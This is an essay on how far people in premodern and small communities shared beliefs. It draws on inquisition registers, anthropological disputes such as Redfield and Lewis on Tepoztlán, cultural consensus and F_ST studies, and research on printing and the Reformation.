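Penalties included prison, pilgrimages, confiscation of property, and large yellow crosses that convicted heretics had to wear on their backs. Five of the people Fournier found guilty died at the stake. Confiscation could ruin a whole family, which gave people a strong reason to say nothing. When Gauzia Clergue, from the village of Montaillou, thought of confessing what she knew about heresy there, her neighbour Pierre Azéma told her that she would lose everything and that her children would have to beg. He also suggested that his daughter might marry one of her sons, and she gave up the idea of confessing. The conversation survives because she later told Fournier about it. Yet one of the heretics' missionaries considered Azéma one of only two men in the village they had to be careful of.

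Few people faced a court. Drelichman and colleagues estimate that the Spanish Inquisition held about 136,000 trials in 356 years, an average of one trial every 21 years in each of Spain's roughly 8,100 present-day municipalities. But the tribunals usually announced their sentences at large public ceremonies, and one trial in a generation was enough to show everybody that careless talk could be punished. The theologian Francisco Peña wrote in a guide for inquisitors that the main purpose of a trial was to serve the public good and frighten others.

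Printing let authors reach people they would never meet, and the authorities responded with lists of forbidden books. The University of Paris issued the first formal list in 1544, the University of Louvain followed in 1546, and the papacy published its own in 1559. The papal list condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion, and the censors banned them only because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Officials in Venice searched the customs house and the bookshops, fined the sellers and burned the books. But a list had much less force outside its issuer's territory, and printers in Protestant German cities kept printing the forbidden authors' works.

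Trials silenced individuals, while lists of banned books could also discourage people from writing new ones. The Stockholm School of Economics paper *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* estimates that censorship reduced the average publications of scholars in Italy by 43%, and that half of this reduction came from scholars choosing work that complied with the rules. The estimate depends on a model of what Italians would have written without censorship, which nobody can observe. If it is even roughly right, readers lost many books beyond those on the lists.

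Rulers could also remove the people who held other beliefs. Spain expelled its Jews in 1492 and the descendants of its Muslims from 1609. Christians who could once ask a Jewish neighbour about Judaism then had to rely on what the clergy told them.

### Montaillou, a village with two faiths

Montaillou lies high in the Pyrenees and had between 200 and 250 inhabitants when Fournier investigated it. Many of them were Cathars, who believed that the spiritual world was good and the material world the work of an evil power. They called themselves the true Christians and held that the Catholic Church had betrayed the teaching of the apostles. A small elite gave up meat and sex, while ordinary believers lived much as their neighbours did and received the Cathars' one great sacrament just before they died. The Authié brothers, notaries who had become missionaries, revived the faith in the village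 in 1300.

Belief generally followed the household. According to Le Roy Ladurie, a farmer and two shepherds out on a walk counted the village's heretics house by house. They counted 36 in eleven "believing" houses and nine more who did not belong to a believing house. These 45 people were about a fifth of the population, but the count left out many children and the powerful Clergue family. Another shepherd, Jean Pellissier, named five houses as free of heresy. Two other witnesses thought that only two of the village's forty or more houses had never been touched by it. The counts differ partly because many households changed sides or included both heretics and non-heretics. Two of the nine heretics outside the believing houses were married women whose husbands may not have agreed with them.

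The heresy survived partly because enforcement relied on local men. Pierre Clergue, the priest, was supposed to deliver the bishop's summonses, and his brother Bernard, the bayle, was supposed to make the arrests. Their family protected the Cathars for years, and one of the Authiés wished that every priest in the world were like the priest of Montaillou. Even so, believers were careful about where they talked. Alazais Azéma discussed heresy only with her son at home and with members of two other Cathar households.

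Catholics also had reasons to be careful. Someone had murdered Arnaud Lizier, an opponent of the Cathars, and the three men on their walk agreed that his house was no longer a danger to them. A villager who kept quiet about the Authiés might have been a secret believer, a Catholic afraid of the Clergues, or someone who did not care.

Almost everyone in Montaillou must have been exposed to both Catholic and Cathar views. Cathars had grown up with the mass, and some of their Catholic neighbours were relatives. Mengarde Buscailh, from the next village, was walking to church one day when her brother-in-law told her that she could pray just as well at home. She answered that a church was the more suitable place, and he concluded that she was "not of the faith". Each had heard the other's case, and neither changed their mind. In Nguyen's terms, this was not an epistemic bubble, but the Cathar claim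 that the Church had betrayed the apostles worked like the core belief of an echo chamber because it gave believers a reason to discount their priests.

Force eventually ended the division. In 1308 the inquisitor of Carcassonne arrested everyone in Montaillou except the young children. The villagers began to denounce one another to try to save themselves, and Fournier's court later completed the suppression. Catharism disappeared from French territory after 1324. Persistent enforcement could therefore destroy a rival religious organisation, which needed missionaries, safe houses and regular meetings.

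### Doubts without a movement

Doubts that people reached alone were harder to suppress. Aude Faure lived in Merviel, another village in Fournier's diocese. Anderson (2009) writes that she was 26 when the tribunal called her in July 1318 and that she confessed at once. She had doubted for a time that the bread and wine of the Eucharist became the body and blood of Christ, and said the Virgin Mary had cured her of the doubt. Her case began when the bishop heard of "certain words and declarations" that she had reportedly made in front of other people, according to SJSU's *Aude, Wife of Guillaume Fauré, of Merviel* (2006), a translation of the court record.

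One of the people Faure had confided in was Ermengarde Garaudy, a neighbour and relative. Garaudy called her a traitress, told her that the village and the house had always been free of heresy, and warned her not to bring a curse on them. Garaudy was describing a unanimous village, but Faure's doubts showed that it was not unanimous. If Faure had kept quiet, Garaudy would have gone on believing that everyone in the village agreed.

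Less than a month after the summons, Faure formally renounced her errors, including her disbelief in the Eucharist. The court gave her a light sentence of pilgrimages and fasts over three years. She also had to attend church on Sundays and to confess and take communion four times a year, which meant receiving the Eucharist more often.

A record from the Castilian town of Soria is less intimate but covers many more people. Between 1486 and 1502 inquisitors there took down 444 statements accusing 247 men and 71 women of religious offences. Some were outbursts, such as the oaths of men losing at bowls, and are weak evidence of what the speaker believed. Others sound more considered. A priest, Diego Mexías, reportedly said that there was nothing but being born and dying, with a nice girlfriend and plenty to eat. Diego de Barrionuevo compared heaven and hell to the bogeyman parents use to frighten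 children. Around 1488 Juana Pérez, a peasant farmer, said that good Jews and good Muslims would be saved too, because otherwise God would have had no reason to make them.

Pérez's remark depended on living in a country with three religions. So did the question of a farmer named Gil Recio, who asked during the war against Muslim Granada how anyone could know which of the three laws God loved best. A shoemaker from a family of converted Jews said that people in the synagogue sat on benches, while people in church kept kneeling and getting up as if playing a game. Inquisitors could punish such comparisons, but people went on making them as long as the other religions were visible.

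The best-known doubter is Domenico Scandella, called Menocchio, a miller from Montereale in north-eastern Italy and the subject of Carlo Ginzburg's *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976). Menocchio told his inquisitors that the elements had once been mixed together in a single mass, as cheese forms from milk, and that angels had appeared in it like worms. He denied that Christ was God and thought that the clergy exploited the poor. He could read, and had obtained about a dozen books, several borrowed from other villagers. Ginzburg compared these books with the trial records and found that Menocchio had changed what he read, often drastically. He attributed the changes to an older oral culture among peasants. After his first trial, in 1584, Menocchio spent about two years in prison. He went home, started talking again, and died at the stake after a second trial in 1599.

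Menocchio had only a few books and was sentenced to prison, yet he still produced a theory of the universe that apparently nobody around him shared. His case shows that narrow exposure need not lead to conventional beliefs, but no one knows how many others there were like him. P. Zambelli raised that question in the title of a 1979 article, "Uno, due, tre, mille Menocchio?" ("One, two, three, a thousand Menocchios?").

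### Could anyone be an unbeliever?

The historian Lucien Febvre argued in the 1940s that real unbelief was hardly thinkable in sixteenth-century Europe. Christianity marked births, marriages and deaths and divided up the day and the year, and even learned people lacked the concepts later atheists used to reason about a world without God. "Atheist" was mainly an insult, so Febvre did not accept that people called atheists had denied God's existence. On this view, punishment mattered less than it seems, because there was little unbelief to punish.

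Susan Reynolds, in *Social Mentalities and the case of Medieval Scepticism* (1991), objected to attributing a single mentality to a whole age. Her examples include a woman in Fournier's register who doubted hell and the resurrection. When asked who had taught her this, the woman said she had thought of it herself. "Even medieval peasants – even peasant women – could think", Reynolds comments. John Arnold added further cases in *Belief and Unbelief in Medieval Europe* (2005). Historians of this school grant that total unbelief is nearly impossible to prove, but argue that ignorance, indifference and strong doubt must have existed and sometimes appear in the records.

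Weltecke accepts that people doubted and that peasant women could think, but she disputes her colleagues' view that doubting is a sign of thinking harder. In the late fourteenth century an English knight carried off the consecrated bread and ate it at home with oysters and onions. He may have picked up the idea from the Lollards, English dissenters who rejected the same doctrine. Or he may have hoped for some magical benefit, or decided for himself that it was ordinary bread. Arnold and Weltecke both point out that there is no method for telling from such an act whether a person holds other beliefs or none. Historians tend to rely instead on their own assumptions about what was possible in the Middle Ages, so either side can cite the knight as evidence.

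Language adds to the difficulty. Aude Faure told the court that she could not *credere in Deum*, which in medieval Latin could mean to trust in God as well as to believe in him. Some eminent scholars have taken her for an unhappy atheist, but Weltecke shows from the rest of the testimony that Faure was sure an almighty God existed, and despaired of his mercy because she could not accept the Eucharist. Historians sometimes translate *infidelitas* as "unbelief", but it meant disloyalty, and covered Muslims, heretics, blasphemers, and Christians who held orthodox beliefs but broke the commandments.

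Febvre may therefore be right that almost nobody before 1600 worked out a theory denying God, and no such theory survives from the Middle Ages. But the stereotype of the unanimous village also requires villagers to have agreed about hell, the soul, the Eucharist and who could be saved, and the cases from Pamiers and Soria count against agreement on all of these.

### How far to trust the records

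Inquisitors looked for deviance, so their records are full of it, but only where an inquisitor was energetic. The bishops of Pamiers before Fournier mostly left heresy alone, and his successors did little about it, so detailed evidence about the region's peasants comes only from his time as bishop. A neighbouring diocese with a less active bishop would look far more orthodox in the records even if its people believed the same things.

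Suspects also spoke under threat, which could lead them to hide their doubts or confess falsely. Faure had good reason to say that her doubts were over, and the lepers in Fournier's one torture case confessed to poisoning wells with powdered toads. Most of the confessions from Montaillou are more believable because prisoners usually corroborated one another, though Fournier pressed them to resolve the remaining differences.

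*Revisiting Montaillou* (Domanska, 2024) surveys the criticism of Le Roy Ladurie's book. Suspects spoke Occitan, but the scribes recorded their testimony in Latin, and two volumes of the register are lost. Le Roy Ladurie turned the scribes' indirect reports into lively dialogue, so some of the book's best conversations are partly his own work. One critic, Pieter Lagrou, complains that Le Roy Ladurie treats accounts of people trying to survive persecution as a portrait of ordinary peasant life. This objection matters most for claims about the villagers' feelings and manner of speech, and less for the lists of Catholic and Cathar houses, on which several witnesses broadly agree.

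Inquisitors also sorted what they heard into their own categories. Le Roy Ladurie treats the Cathars as a church with a doctrine, rites and missionaries. Rist (2015) sets out the challenge to this view. R. I. Moore argues that medieval clergymen exaggerated how organised the Cathars were and helped to manufacture their importance, and Mark Pegg denies that there ever was a Cathar heresy. Many historians replied that this revision had gone too far. In a review of the essay collection *Cathars in Question* (2016), Lamanna describes a choice between seeing Catharism as a distinct movement with links to similar heresies elsewhere and seeing it as unconnected local beliefs that medieval records and modern historians have distorted.

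Whether the Cathars were a movement affects how dissent reached a place like Montaillou. If they were, a village heretic was in touch with a long-distance network and so had wider exposure than Catholic neighbours. If they were not, villages produced more variety by themselves than the inquisitors realised. The witnesses in Fournier's register name the Authiés and the houses they visited, so the older view, that the Cathars were a movement, looks safer for this late and well-documented case than for the twelfth century. On either view, the people of Montaillou disagreed with one another about religion.

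The registers do not show how common such disagreement was elsewhere. If Soria and its surroundings had 10,000 adults (an invented figure), the 318 people accused would be about 3% of them. That would be the true share of offenders if neighbours reported every one, but the share would be about 32% if they reported only one in ten. Nobody knows the rate of reporting, which must have varied with the mood of the town and the number of old quarrels in it. The accused were mostly craftsmen, clergy and professionals, with few tenant farmers, so Soria is better evidence for towns than for villages.

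### Public agreement and private belief

Fear of denunciation can make a divided community look united, even to its own members. In a hypothetical village of 100 adults, 30 doubt that hell exists. A doubter who confides in a neighbour at random has about a 70% chance of picking a believer. If one believer in ten would report the conversation, each conversation carries about a 7% risk of being reported. Someone who confides in ten people has a slightly better than even chance of ending up before a court. Most of the 30 will therefore tell nobody, or only a husband or a sister. Believers and doubters alike see full attendance at mass and conclude that everyone else believes, so each doubter feels alone. Social psychologists call this shared mistake pluralistic ignorance.

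The people in this village hold different beliefs, but they rarely hear about the differences, and their children hear even less. A child whose parents hide their doubts learns only the public version, and may come to believe what the parents merely recited. Fear can therefore produce real agreement after a generation or two, as long as nobody arrives at the same doubts independently. The cases of Faure, Menocchio and the woman who doubted hell suggest that people did keep arriving at them, though each had to work them out from scratch.

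Distrust of neighbours may have outlasted the Inquisition. Drelichman and colleagues assembled 67,521 records of Spanish trials and linked 57,924 of them to a present-day municipality. They measured the intensity of persecution in each municipality as the share of years with surviving records in which the Inquisition tried at least one inhabitant. They compared this measure with modern data, allowing for region, population, terrain, inhabitants' age and distance to the nearest tribunal.

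Where the Inquisition persecuted more intensely, Spaniards are now poorer, less educated and more religious, and trust one another less. Median income per head, estimated from the brightness of lights at night, was €19,450 in places without recorded persecution and below €18,000 where the Inquisition had been active in more than three years out of four. Persecution in half of all years, compared with none, was associated with a 2.7 percentage point lower share of people with secondary or higher education, which averaged 47.5%. To measure trust, pollsters asked more than 26,000 Spaniards between 2006 and 2015 whether most people can be trusted. One standard deviation more persecution was associated with 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations less trust. It was also associated with 1.3% to 3.7% more church attendance.

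Drelichman and colleagues tested whether inquisitors had chosen places that were already poor or devout. They used early hospitals as a sign of wealth, since a town needed money to build one. Persecution was five times as intense in places with an early hospital, which suggests that inquisitors preferred richer towns. After the researchers controlled for hospitals, the link between persecution and income shrank by a third and the link with church attendance by about half, but the links with education and trust remained.

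The results for trust are fragile. Together, the factors in the main analysis explain only 5% of the differences in trust between municipalities. Slightly over half of all municipalities have no recorded trial, and for many of them the documents may be lost. Drelichman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot strictly establish causation. Towns whose people already distrusted one another may have sent the inquisitors more denunciations, and there are no measurements of trust from before the Inquisition began in 1478 that could rule this out.

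## How far people in small communities agreed

Inquisition registers record people who disagreed with their neighbours and were caught, so they do not show how far everyone else agreed. For much of the twentieth century, the standard view in sociology and anthropology was that people in small, isolated communities agreed about almost everything.

### The theory of the homogeneous community

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim gave the theory its classic form in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893). In what he called mechanical solidarity, people feel bound to one another because they share beliefs and sentiments. In organic solidarity, they need one another because they do different work, as a baker needs a miller. Durkheim associated mechanical solidarity with small, simple societies and saw evidence of it in their law, which mainly punished people for violating shared beliefs and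 sentiments. But harsh punishment is weak evidence of shared belief, because the authorities may punish dissent when it is common, as they did in Montaillou.

In *The Folk Society* (1947), the anthropologist Robert Redfield described a type of society that is small, isolated, nonliterate and homogeneous, and contrasted it with the modern city. He argued that its members become alike because they communicate little with outsiders and a great deal with one another. Both conditions matter, since castaways from several ships may be few and isolated but have not yet talked to one another long enough to become alike. The old have authority because they have heard the most and, without books, nobody can check their accounts against written ones. In the pure form of such a society, everyone knows and believes the same things.

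People can travel widely and still be isolated in this sense. Most men of Chichicastenango, in the highlands of Guatemala, travelled far and spent much of their time away, yet each village in the region kept its own customs. Redfield thought that the travellers had little intimate communication with the people they met. The long journeys in English court records therefore do not refute the theory on their own, because a trader can visit a fair every month and talk only about prices there.

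Redfield acknowledged that individual differences keep any real society from being fully uniform, and that men and women know different things. But he thought folk societies were uniform enough that a researcher could describe one fairly well by learning what a few of its members think. Asking so few people makes disagreement easy to miss. If 80% of a village holds some belief, three villagers chosen at random will all give the same answer 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and a researcher who asks only one villager has no other answer to compare. The anthropologist Norbert Ross and colleagues later complained that published accounts of what a people knows are often "an artificial collage of knowledge bits" from different individuals. Often no single member of the community knows everything in the account.

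### The dispute over Tepoztlán

Redfield had developed the idea after fieldwork in Tepoztlán, a town south of Mexico City and the subject of his 1930 book. Oscar Lewis began working there in 1943, intending to add to Redfield's study. By 1948 he was writing to Redfield that their interpretations had diverged. In *Life in a Mexican Village: Tepoztlán Restudied* (1951), Lewis reported a good deal of conflict and distrust where Redfield had described an orderly traditional life. He dismissed the notion that people in folk cultures get on better or suffer less frustration as "Rousseauian romanticism".

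*Ideal Types and Aging Glands* (Stocking and Redfield, 1989) reproduces Redfield's side of the argument. He replied that the folk society was "an imagined construct" and that no actual society fully conformed to it. Tepoztlán resembled it in many respects, being "relatively isolated and homogeneous", but belonged somewhere in the middle, among peasant societies. He agreed that families there undoubtedly had tensions and conflicts. He wondered whether he had not met a hostile people because he had found the doors that were open to him, or because the town had changed in twenty-two years. Later he added that he and Lewis had asked different questions. Lewis accepted this in 1954, saying he had asked what made the people of Tepoztlán unhappy because he thought Redfield had already covered what made them happy.

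Redfield regarded the folk society as a limiting case, a device for suggesting questions that made no claims about any real place. He compared Lewis's criticisms to blaming a parlour lamp for not cooking the soup. If the folk society is only such a device, Lewis's evidence can't refute it, but it is also no evidence that real villagers agreed. Redfield did make a factual claim when he called Tepoztlán relatively homogeneous, but nobody had measured how homogeneous it was.

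Redfield also accepted that the features of the folk society need not occur together. Some Guatemalan societies were isolated and homogeneous, but family organisation was weak and life was secular and individualistic. Contact with outsiders could also make a rural culture more varied without making it more like a city. Lewis argued that Spanish ploughs, oxen and folk beliefs had done this in Tepoztlán, and Redfield said he had found much the same among Maya villagers who added Spanish rituals to their own.

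Much of the dispute was about harmony, which is different from agreement. Two brothers suing each other over a field may agree about God, marriage and how to plant maize. They may even agree on the rules of inheritance and disagree only about which of them their father meant to favour. Lewis's evidence of conflict therefore does more to weaken the claim that villagers lived in harmony than the claim that they held the same beliefs.

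Writers on medieval Europe have confused the two in a similar way. In villages with open fields, each family's strips of land lay scattered among everyone else's, so people had to cooperate over ploughing and grazing. Some historians inferred that the villagers also had close emotional bonds and a common spirit. Critics replied that economic necessity alone explains the cooperation, and that there was little or no evidence for the romantic version.

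### Measuring agreement

In 1986 the anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder published a way to test whether a community shares a single set of answers. In their method, cultural consensus analysis, researchers first ask many people the same questions and record how often each pair gives the same answer. They put the results in an agreement matrix, with one row and one column for each person.

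The method assumes that the culture has one accepted answer to each question. Each person knows a certain share of these answers, which is that person's competence, and guesses the rest. On yes-or-no questions, two people match whenever both know the answer, and half the time otherwise. If their competences are d₁ and d₂, then

share of matching answers = d₁d₂ + (1 − d₁d₂)/2

so doubling the share of matches and subtracting 1 leaves d₁d₂, the agreement that is not due to guessing.

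Suppose three villagers, Ann, Ben and Cal, answer a long list of questions. Ann matches Ben on 86% of them and Cal on 72.5%, while Ben matches Cal on 70%. After the correction, the figures are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Ann's competence is the square root of 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40, which is 0.9. Ben's is then 0.8 and Cal's is 0.5, so the researcher can tell that Ann knows the most without knowing any of the right answers.

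With more people, factor analysis finds the set of competences that best fits the whole matrix. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern of agreement the factor accounts for. By convention, researchers accept a consensus if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second. They also check that nobody has a negative score on the first factor. Two camps that gave opposite answers to everything would easily pass the ratio test, because membership of a camp would explain all the agreement. However, everyone in one of the camps would have a negative score.

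A consensus in this sense is much weaker than unanimity. If everyone in a village has a competence of 0.5, any two people give the same answer only 62.5% of the time, but the village can still pass the test. The villagers share a single standard but know it to different degrees.

#### Fish in Siribinha

*Cultural consensus and intracultural diversity in ethnotaxonomy* (Renck, Apgaua and colleagues, 2022) applied the method in Siribinha, a fishing village of about 500 people in north-eastern Brazil. No road connected the village to other places until the 1990s, and most residents still live by fishing or gathering shellfish. Such a village should be among the most likely modern communities to have one shared way of thinking about fish.

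The researchers first asked 91 residents which fish they knew, and the residents named 197 kinds in all. The *tainha*, a mullet, appeared on 85 of the 91 lists, and 33 kinds came up often enough, or early enough in the lists, to count as important to the village. But 73 kinds appeared on only one list each.

Next, 45 of the residents looked at photographs of ten important fish, three at a time, and picked the one that differed most from the other two. The thirty sets of three showed each pair of fish together exactly twice. The researchers calculated how similar each resident considered every pair, then how closely the residents' judgements matched. The first eigenvalue was only 1.56 times the second, far too low to indicate a consensus, and some residents had negative scores.

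Men and women sorted the fish differently, and so did people with different occupations. Most went by appearance, but others considered taste, price, where the fish lived or how hard it was to catch. Several people set apart the *xaréu* (a jack with dark meat) and a catfish without scales. One man explained that both were *carregado*, meaning that people with wounds, or women who have just given birth, should avoid them because the fish are thought to cause inflammation.

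The result is evidence against the assumption that a small community classifies the world in a single way. It is weaker evidence that villagers disagree about facts. Nobody told them what kind of difference to look for, so two people could agree on every fact about the *xaréu* and still sort it differently, one by shape and the other by flavour. The test also covered only ten fish. Renck and colleagues think villagers would have grouped several kinds of catfish together if a longer test had been practical, though they doubt that this would have produced a consensus.

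Other communities do share a classification. Renck and colleagues contrast their findings with two studies that each found a common way of organising species. Norbert Ross's team studied how Tzotzil Maya people in the Mexican highlands classify plants, and the other study examined how Native American and majority-culture fishing experts in Wisconsin classify freshwater fish. The Wisconsin experts came from two cultures, so people evidently do not need to live in the same small community to classify species alike, and familiarity with the same lakes can be enough.

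### Four herding peoples in Kenya

Consensus analysis tests agreement inside one community. To find out whether neighbouring communities believed different things, researchers need to ask the same questions in several. Handley and Mathew did this with the 759 herders in northern Kenya, who belonged to four ethnic groups with separate languages: the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana. The groups range in size from about 60,000 Rendille to a million Turkana. They move their animals across neighbouring and sometimes overlapping land, compete for water and pasture, and raid one another's livestock.

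The 49 statements about right conduct covered cooperation, crime and punishment, raiding, family life, and customs that mark group membership. Handley and Mathew calculated cultural F_ST for every statement and every pair of groups, then averaged the results over all 49 statements. They compared ethnic groups with each other, clans with other clans of the same ethnic group, and three territorial sections of the Turkana, each with rights to its own grazing area.

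The averages between ethnic groups ranged from 0.087 to 0.215, so even for the two peoples that differed most, nearly four-fifths of the variation in norms was among members of the same group. The averages between clans or territorial sections ranged from 0.002 to 0.058, so at least 94% of the variation was within a clan or section.

If half of all the people in two equal groups accept a norm, the highest figure, an F_ST of 0.215, would mean that about 73% of one group and 27% of the other accept it. Two members of the same group would then give the same answer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for any two people. Because the figure is an average across norms, the two groups could be nearly unanimous on opposite sides of a few norms and hardly differ on the others.

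The smallest values may reflect no difference at all, because Handley and Mathew's formula does not correct for chance in who was interviewed. If two clans had identical views and researchers questioned 50 people in each, chance alone would produce an F_ST of about 1/(2 × 50), or 0.01. Marriage customs may also help keep the clans alike. People marry outside their clan, and a wife joins her husband's, so every clan includes many women who grew up in another one.

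In this study, people in different clans and grazing areas held almost the same mixture of views. Larger differences appeared only between peoples who spoke different languages. These peoples met at wells and in raids, and knew one another well enough to make treaties, but their norms remained distinct. Handley and Mathew favour the explanation that people who move to a new group tend to adopt its customs, so migration does not blend cultures as it blends genes.

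The herders also approved less of cooperating with strangers from groups that differed more from their own. They judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock. When F_ST between the herder's group and the stranger's rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that the herder would approve of the cooperative choice fell by nearly half. There were exceptions. Because the Rendille are few and depend on the Samburu's friendship, they were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, even though they shared more norms with the clan.

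#### Borders or gradual change

Groups can have a sizeable F_ST without any boundary between them. Ross and Atkinson (2016), in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure*, argue that apparent cultural groups may be points on a gradient. For example, the share of people who hold a belief might fall by one percentage point per mile along a 40-mile road, from 70% at one end to 30% at the other. F_ST would be 0.16 between the two ends but about 0.0001 between villages a mile apart. A traveller who saw only the two ends would report two distinct peoples, even though villagers who stayed within ten miles of home would cross no border and meet only slight differences.

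This is a real possibility in Kenya, where F_ST and geographical distance had a correlation of 0.93. Handley and Mathew found that distance did not significantly affect approval of cooperation after controlling for F_ST, but the effects of two such closely correlated measures are hard to separate. Norms about raiding were less closely correlated with distance (0.63) and best predicted cooperation, which is some evidence that group membership matters in its own right.

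### Modern countries, songs and folktales

By this measure, small herding societies do not stand out from modern countries. Handley and Mathew compare their results with those of Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, who compared the United States and China with other countries using the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and beliefs. That team found values of 0.10 to 0.20 between countries and up to 0.12 within them. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* uses the same team's index, based on 170,247 people in 85 nations, to describe the backgrounds of foreign students at an American business school. The students' home countries had distances from the United States ranging from 0.025 to 0.192.

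Neighbouring peoples in Kenya thus differ from one another about as much as many pairs of modern countries do. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions, and Beheim and Bell's warning about comparing F_ST across traits applies here. How much groups differ also depends heavily on the topic. *Religion and global cultural diversity*, which analyses the World Values Survey and a similar European survey, found that countries differ 5 to 10 times more in how important people consider religion than in how important they consider family, politics or work. The five categories in the Kenyan questionnaire did not include religion. Islam strongly influences the Borana whom Handley and Mathew interviewed, so questions about God might well have shown larger differences between them and the other three peoples.

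*Cross-cultural musical diversity and implications for its use in studying human migration* (Rzeszutek, 2011) measured variation in songs instead of opinions. The study coded 421 traditional group songs from 16 peoples in Taiwan and the northern Philippines for 26 features, such as rhythm, pitch and form. About 98% of the variation was between songs of the same people, and the other 2% was between peoples (0.021 on a relative of F_ST that allows for degrees of difference).

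The table gives the measured values. Its last column shows how two groups of equal size would split over a yes-or-no belief that half of their combined members hold.

| Groups compared | What researchers measured | F_ST or similar value | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clans or territorial sections in northern Kenya | 49 norms | 0.002–0.058 | from 52% and 48% to 62% and 38% |
| Ethnic groups in northern Kenya | 49 norms | 0.087–0.215 | from 65% and 35% to 73% and 27% |
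| Groups within modern countries | survey answers | up to 0.12 | up to 67% and 33% |
| The United States or China and other countries | survey answers | 0.10–0.20 | from 66% and 34% to 72% and 28% |
| Peoples of Taiwan and the northern Philippines | features of 421 songs | 0.021 | does not apply |

The study compared songs, not singers, so the figure for songs does not mean that people in these societies had varied tastes or opinions. One woman might know both a wedding song and a headhunting song that sound nothing alike. The figure does show that a small community can have a varied culture even if all its members share all of it. The archives probably lack some kinds of song, and adding them would most likely have raised the variety within each people further.

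The study also shows what researchers miss when they describe a people by its typical custom. In the 1960s the folklorist Alan Lomax had compared more than 200 cultures by reducing about ten songs from each to a single profile. When Rzeszutek built similar profiles for the 16 peoples, the distances between them had a correlation of 0.73 with the distances based on all the songs. The profiles were a reasonable guide to which peoples differed most, but they left out the variation within each people, which was 98% of the total.

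Songs also cross borders easily. Rzeszutek, Savage and Brown concluded in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* that peoples had often borrowed musical features from one another or arrived at them independently. The Paiwan and Rukai of Taiwan speak different languages but have recently been in contact, and their music did not differ on the study's measure. Folktales have spread widely too. Researchers studying a single tale collected 700 variants from 31 European countries, so people in places with little else in common were telling recognisably the same story.

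### What the measurements leave out

All these communities are modern, so it is risky to treat them as equivalent to a village in 1700. The Kenyan herders live in a state with hospitals and food relief, and two of the stories they judged involved those services. Siribinha had had a road for a generation when the researchers arrived. Contact with the outside world may have introduced disagreements that earlier villagers did not have, and may also have reduced the differences between neighbouring groups. If so, earlier communities were closer to the stereotype, with more agreement within each one and larger differences between them. On the other hand, a parish in England or France belonged to a church with a common creed, and nothing comparable united the four peoples in Kenya. Neighbouring parishes may therefore have differed less in their official religion than the Turkana and the Borana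 do in their norms.

People may agree more about norms than about facts, because they can be punished for breaking norms. A Turkana warrior who shows cowardice on a raid can expect a beating and a fine from men of his own age, so he has good reason to know what they consider right. A mistaken idea about what causes drought need not bring any punishment. However, people may also tell an interviewer what the group expects to hear. Local assistants who spoke the herders' languages carried out many of the Kenyan interviews, which helped people understand the questions but may have made it harder to admit to an unpopular view.

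The choice of questions probably makes communities look more divided than they are. Handley and Mathew chose 49 norms that were easy to understand, mattered to herders and covered a range of subjects. They tested the list in only one Turkana area, to avoid picking norms that would exaggerate the differences between groups. But researchers have little reason to ask about something nobody has thought to dispute, and F_ST is undefined for a statement that everyone accepts. Few people would ask a herder whether cattle are worth owning, or a medieval peasant whether the sun goes round the earth.

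## What changed when print, radio and television arrived

Villagers may agree about something only because they have never heard anyone deny it. If so, their beliefs should start to change when a new medium exposes them to opposing views. Researchers have looked for such changes after the arrival of new media, from the printing press to the mobile internet.

The effects of a new medium are hard to measure, mainly because printers, broadcasters and phone companies usually went first to larger and richer places, which already had more contact with the outside world. Simply comparing places with and without the medium confuses its effects with these older differences. The best studies therefore use something that affected whether the medium arrived but had no other influence on what people thought, such as a mountain that blocks a television signal.

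The studies mostly report averages, and the same change in an average can make a village's beliefs either more or less varied. If p is the share of villagers who hold a belief, variation is p(1 − p), which is highest when they are evenly split. A fall in that share from 90% to 70% raises variation from 0.09 to 0.21, while a fall from 30% to 10% lowers it from 0.21 to 0.09.

### Printing presses and the Reformation

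Johann Gutenberg invented Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500 printers had produced nearly eight million books. Martin Luther began his public attack on church practices in 1517, and by 1520 his 30 publications had sold over 300,000 copies.

Most people could not read, so the reformers wrote pamphlets of about eight pages that someone could read aloud in a public place. They also printed illustrated sheets that mocked the pope. Transport was expensive and there was no copyright, so a pamphlet usually spread when a printer in another town reprinted it, and cheap copies were much easier to get in towns with a press. Priests who read the pamphlets then preached the new ideas, so many people first encountered them through sermons rather than print.

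*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) estimates that European cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600 than cities without one. In the raw figures for Europe as a whole, however, cities with a press were, if anything, less likely to become Protestant, partly because the Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers and presses were common in cities with bishops.

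Rubin solved this by using each city's distance from Mainz. The early printers were Gutenberg's apprentices and business partners, and they kept secret the alloys used to cast metal type, so printing spread outward from Mainz in rough circles. A city closer to Mainz was more likely to have a press, regardless of its people's views of the pope. Rubin used only the differences in printing that this distance could explain, and controlled for population, bishops, universities, trade, and distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli were based.

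Rubin (2012), an earlier version of the paper, estimates by this method that a press made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 43.6 points in 1560 and 28.7 points in 1600. An ordinary regression with the same controls shows no significant effect in 1530, then 9.4 points in 1560 and 11.0 in 1600. Rubin attributes the gap to Church influence, which would have attracted printers and held back the Reformation, and which the ordinary regression misses. That is plausible, but the larger figures depend on the assumption that being near Mainz mattered only because of printing. Mainz lies on the Rhine, a major trade route, so nearby cities may also have had more visitors with new ideas, although Rubin did control for access to water and to markets. The evidence that printing helped the Reformation is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it helped.

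Competition between printers probably mattered too. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a column by researchers who studied over 190 cities and towns, reports that places with more printing firms on the eve of the Reformation later produced more Protestant works. This held even after the researchers accounted for the amount and subjects of each place's earlier printing. A possible reason is that authorities could control one printer more easily than several rivals.

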